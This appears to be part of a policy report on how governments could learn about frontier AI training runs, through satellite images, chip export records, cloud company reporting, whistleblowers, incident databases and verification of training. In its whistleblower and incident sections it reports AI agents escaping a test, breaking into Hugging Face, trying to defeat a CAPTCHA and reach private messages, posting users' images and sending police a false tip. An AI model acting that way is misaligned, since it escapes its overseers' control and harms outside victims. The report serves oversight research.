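Errors of this size matter little for a compute threshold, since Abilene could pass 10^26 within days on any of these figures. It is harder to tell whether the chips are training a model or serving customers, because a satellite image looks the same in both cases. A developer that spread a 10^26 run over 90 days would need only about 32,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% of the site. They would draw about 26 MW, a quarter of one building's power. Epoch warns that it may miss data centres below 100 MW. Its database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Even at a site it knows well, it often cannot tell which developer is renting the chips.

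A government could learn more than Epoch by getting detailed meter readings from electricity companies. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate and exchange results in step, so their power use rises and falls together. When chips are serving customers, their power use is usually smoother and follows the time of day. The readings might reveal training, unless the operator had smoothed out the swings with batteries or software.

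Officials would also need their own analysts to read satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch publishes its method but not detailed instructions for reading the images, while the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its model privately. This skill is also useful for studying foreign developers that don't have to report to the government. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November 2026 study of a Huawei data centre at Horinger, in China.

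### Chip sales and export licences

A government that knew about every sale of AI chips would know roughly how much computing power each buyer had. The United States comes closest to this for exports to China. A rule of 15 January in the Federal Register (2026) lets companies apply, case by case, to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. The applicant must state how many of these chips it has shipped within the United States and explain how the buyer will keep out unauthorised remote users. It must also list remote users that are in, or have a parent company in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

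These records identify the first buyer and the expected users, but they don't show what anyone later does with the chips. Chips can also reach a company through its offices in another country. Bloomberg Law's *US Moves to Close AI Chip Loophole for China Firms Abroad* (2026) reported in May that the Commerce Department would enforce licence requirements for Chinese companies' operations abroad, which exporters may have been able to supply through a loophole. In March the department had withdrawn a draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). That rule would have burdened exporters heavily but given officials a much fuller list of foreign buyers.

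Sales inside the United States need no export licence, so the Commerce Department receives more detail about a Chinese company buying H200s than about an American developer buying faster chips.

### What cloud companies could report

Cloud companies know who rents their chips, how many they rent and for how long. Biden's 2023 executive order directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring US cloud companies to report any foreign customer that paid them to train a large model that might help with cyberattacks. Each report would have to give at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run.

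Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty would cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster above the order's size threshold. A foreign developer could therefore have avoided any report by training for longer on a smaller cluster.

Commerce published its proposal in January 2024, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It had two main parts:

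- Cloud companies would collect customers' names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses, and verify the identity of foreign customers. For a corporate customer, they would also have to identify anyone who controlled it or owned at least 25% of it.
- They would report a foreign customer's training run when they had "knowledge" of it. The Bureau defined this to include awareness of a high probability, which it would infer if a company deliberately avoided the facts.

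The proposal also covered foreign resellers of US cloud services, but it did not treat a US company's foreign subsidiary as a US cloud company, which may have left a loophole. Some commenters on an earlier version doubted that identity checks would work at all, because skilled attackers know how to evade them.

The rule never took effect, as far as public records show. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as a proposal in March 2025, and no final version appears to have followed. Trump revoked the 2023 order, which had instructed Commerce to require reports on AI training. A notice of 24 March in the Federal Register (2026) extended the underlying national emergency and still listed the January 2021 order on verifying foreign customers' identities. Commerce could still finalize the identity checks, but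 it would probably need a new instruction from the president or Congress before it could require reports on training runs.

Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the Bureau does not regard cloud computing as an export, so a Chinese company may be able to rent chips that it could not buy. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would let the Bureau require licences for such remote access. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* criticises the Senate's version for covering customers that rent the machines themselves but not those that train a model on a platform the cloud company manages. IAPS cites reports that China could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would increase its access to advanced AI computing by about 60%. Officials would learn about some of this use from licence applications, but only when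 customers or cloud companies followed the rules.

The Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026) says US law generally prohibits cloud companies from giving their customers' records to the government. The bill, U.S. Congress' *Cloud Security Act* (2026), would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries.

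None of these measures would cover an American developer. OpenAI could train a model of any size at Abilene without Oracle having to tell anyone. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader role for cloud companies, which would keep records of large training runs for regulators, verify what customers reported and help enforce the rules. The paper argues that a cloud company can estimate how much compute a customer has used, and whether for training or for serving users, from information it mostly has already, without reading the customer's code or data.

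Billing records alone can rule out some training runs. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million hours of H100 time, so a customer that had paid for only 7 million hours could not have done it on those chips. A bill for 69 million hours would not prove that such a run took place, because the customer may have spent part of that time on other work.

The proposal works best when the developer and the cloud company are separate businesses. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so its cloud records would be another form of self-reporting. A developer could also do its pre-training with one cloud company and its reinforcement learning with another. Neither company would see the total, so a regulator would have to add up reports from both. *Governing Through the Cloud* also acknowledges that oversight can conflict with customers' privacy, and that other countries would need to adopt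 similar rules. Without those rules, customers could move their work abroad.

### Employees who come forward

Employees may know about events that a cloud company's count of chip-hours would not show, such as a model escaping from a test or managers ignoring a warning. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a danger to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

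These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A security engineer who responds to alerts probably qualifies. A researcher who notices agents exchanging passwords during a training run may not, and a contractor at an outside testing company does not. Other employees can use California's general whistleblower law, but it mainly protects reports of suspected legal violations. State officials thought OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face intrusion, so an employee outside the safety team might have struggled to identify a violation to report.

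The EU protects a wider group, which includes contractors and former staff. Its whistleblower law has applied to reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026, and the AI Office opened an anonymous channel for these reports in November 2025. But many people who train frontier models work in California, where an EU ban on retaliation would be hard to enforce, so anonymity may be more useful to them than the legal protection.

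U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to protect employees who report AI security flaws or violations of federal law, whatever their role in the company. A separate proposal in Congress would reward and protect people who report breaches of export controls. Their information would have to be new to the Commerce Department and come from their own knowledge or analysis. This could expose a cloud company that secretly served a banned customer, but it would do little to expose a lawful training run that went wrong.

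The Hugging Face intrusion shows that insiders can add evidence. The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the agents' escape and been ignored. According to the article's headline, they had warned that OpenAI "wasn't doing enough about security". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* includes an excerpt. The emails suggest that senior managers received a general warning and did not act on it, which is a different failure from missing the signs in May and June. METR's investigators could not have settled this, because they had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards.

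The public learned of the story from a newspaper after the damage had happened. The emails would have been far more useful to a regulator in the spring, when officials could have asked OpenAI how it was responding.

### Victims, researchers and incident databases

Victims have their own logs, which a developer cannot edit. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement before OpenAI knew its models were responsible. A week after OpenAI's disclosure, a technology executive said the same agents had also compromised a customer of the New York company Modal Labs, according to a Reuters story in the AI Incident Database.

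Outside researchers can reconstruct events from the traces that agents leave on the internet. On 25 September a start-up called Parse published a detailed account of the July attack. AI Incident Database summarises its findings:

- Between 9 and 13 July, the agents created nearly a million shortened web links for the attack.
- They tried to use another AI model to get past a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors.
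- They also tried to reach private messages on Hugging Face's Slack.

Parse could not confirm that all these attempts had succeeded. OpenAI replied that the findings were consistent with activity it was already investigating. The same kind of outside work revealed the German wiki and RubyGems cases.

However, researchers and victims can study only what leaves the developer's network. When OpenAI's agents first tried to reach the internet on 8 May, they failed, and nobody outside the company could have seen the attempt. Victims may also overlook what reaches them, as the Philadelphia police did with the false tip from an Anthropic model.

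Public incident databases collect these accounts. The AI Incident Database entry on Hugging Face contains 12 reports and links to similar cases, including one in which OpenAI agents reportedly posted ChatGPT users' images to outside websites 53 times. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from news reports. Both help officials spot patterns, such as agents repeatedly abusing the same kind of service.

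Neither database is a reliable count of incidents, because both can include only events that have become public. Three of the 12 Hugging Face reports are statements by the companies involved, and the editors inferred the date of the attack from Hugging Face's account.

### Checking the training itself

Technical verification would let an inspector check a developer's account of a training run against the computation itself. Yonadav Shavit set out a complete design in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). It works in four steps:

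1. Software built into each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps the data, code and saved copies of the model from every large run.
3. An inspector picks chips at random and asks the developer to show which declared run produced each fingerprint.
4. The inspector repeats short stretches of that run to check that they lead from one saved copy to the next.

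Inspectors can greatly reduce this work by checking chips at random. Suppose a developer hides a run on 3% of the roughly 395,000 chips at Abilene. If an inspector examines k chips chosen at random, the chance of missing all the chips involved is 0.97^k, which falls below 5% at 99 chips. The method fails if the developer can alter the fingerprints or has chips that the inspector doesn't know about, so governments would also have to track chip sales.

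Parts of the design already work. Nvidia's H100 can prove to a remote computer that it is genuine and which built-in software it is running. Repeating a stretch of training is harder, because different chips round numbers slightly differently and the differences build up. An inspector who repeats an honest developer's training could therefore get a different result. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh solved this problem for models of up to 117 million parameters in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), where they reproduced training exactly on three types of Nvidia chip. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has about 3,500 times as many parameters.

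Cryptography could remove the need to show an inspector the training data. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) describes a system that lets a developer prove it trained a model as claimed without revealing the data or the weights. Checking a proof took 130 milliseconds, but producing one took about 15 minutes per training step for a model with only 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

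For frontier training, the practical options are to check billing and chip records and, with the developer's cooperation, to repeat selected parts of a training run. Chip fingerprinting is still only a design, and it would require chip makers to install software that owners could not tamper with. If verification worked at this scale, officials could also be sure that the model they were testing was the one the developer had trained, not a safer substitute.

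### Which facts a government could establish

Without a developer's cooperation, officials would be much more likely to learn the scale, location and timing of its training than the model's abilities or behaviour.

| Fact | Best outside evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the hardware | Satellite images and permits | Small sites are easy to miss |
| Amount of hardware | Power estimates and chip sales | Power estimates can be wrong by a factor of 1.4 or more |
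| Timing and size of a run | Cloud companies' records | No independent record if the developer owns the data centre |
| What the model can do | Tests by officials or researchers | Usually impossible before release without the developer's consent |
| What the model did inside the company | An employee's account | Nobody may come forward |
| What the model did outside the company | Victims' logs and traces online | The victim may not notice, or may not know whose model it was |

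As long as Congress keeps the Defense Production Act in force, the US government could use section 705 to demand records from Oracle instead of OpenAI. Those records would probably show if OpenAI had reported only a tenth of the compute it used at Abilene, but they wouldn't reveal that an otherwise accurate report had left out an agent's escape from a test.
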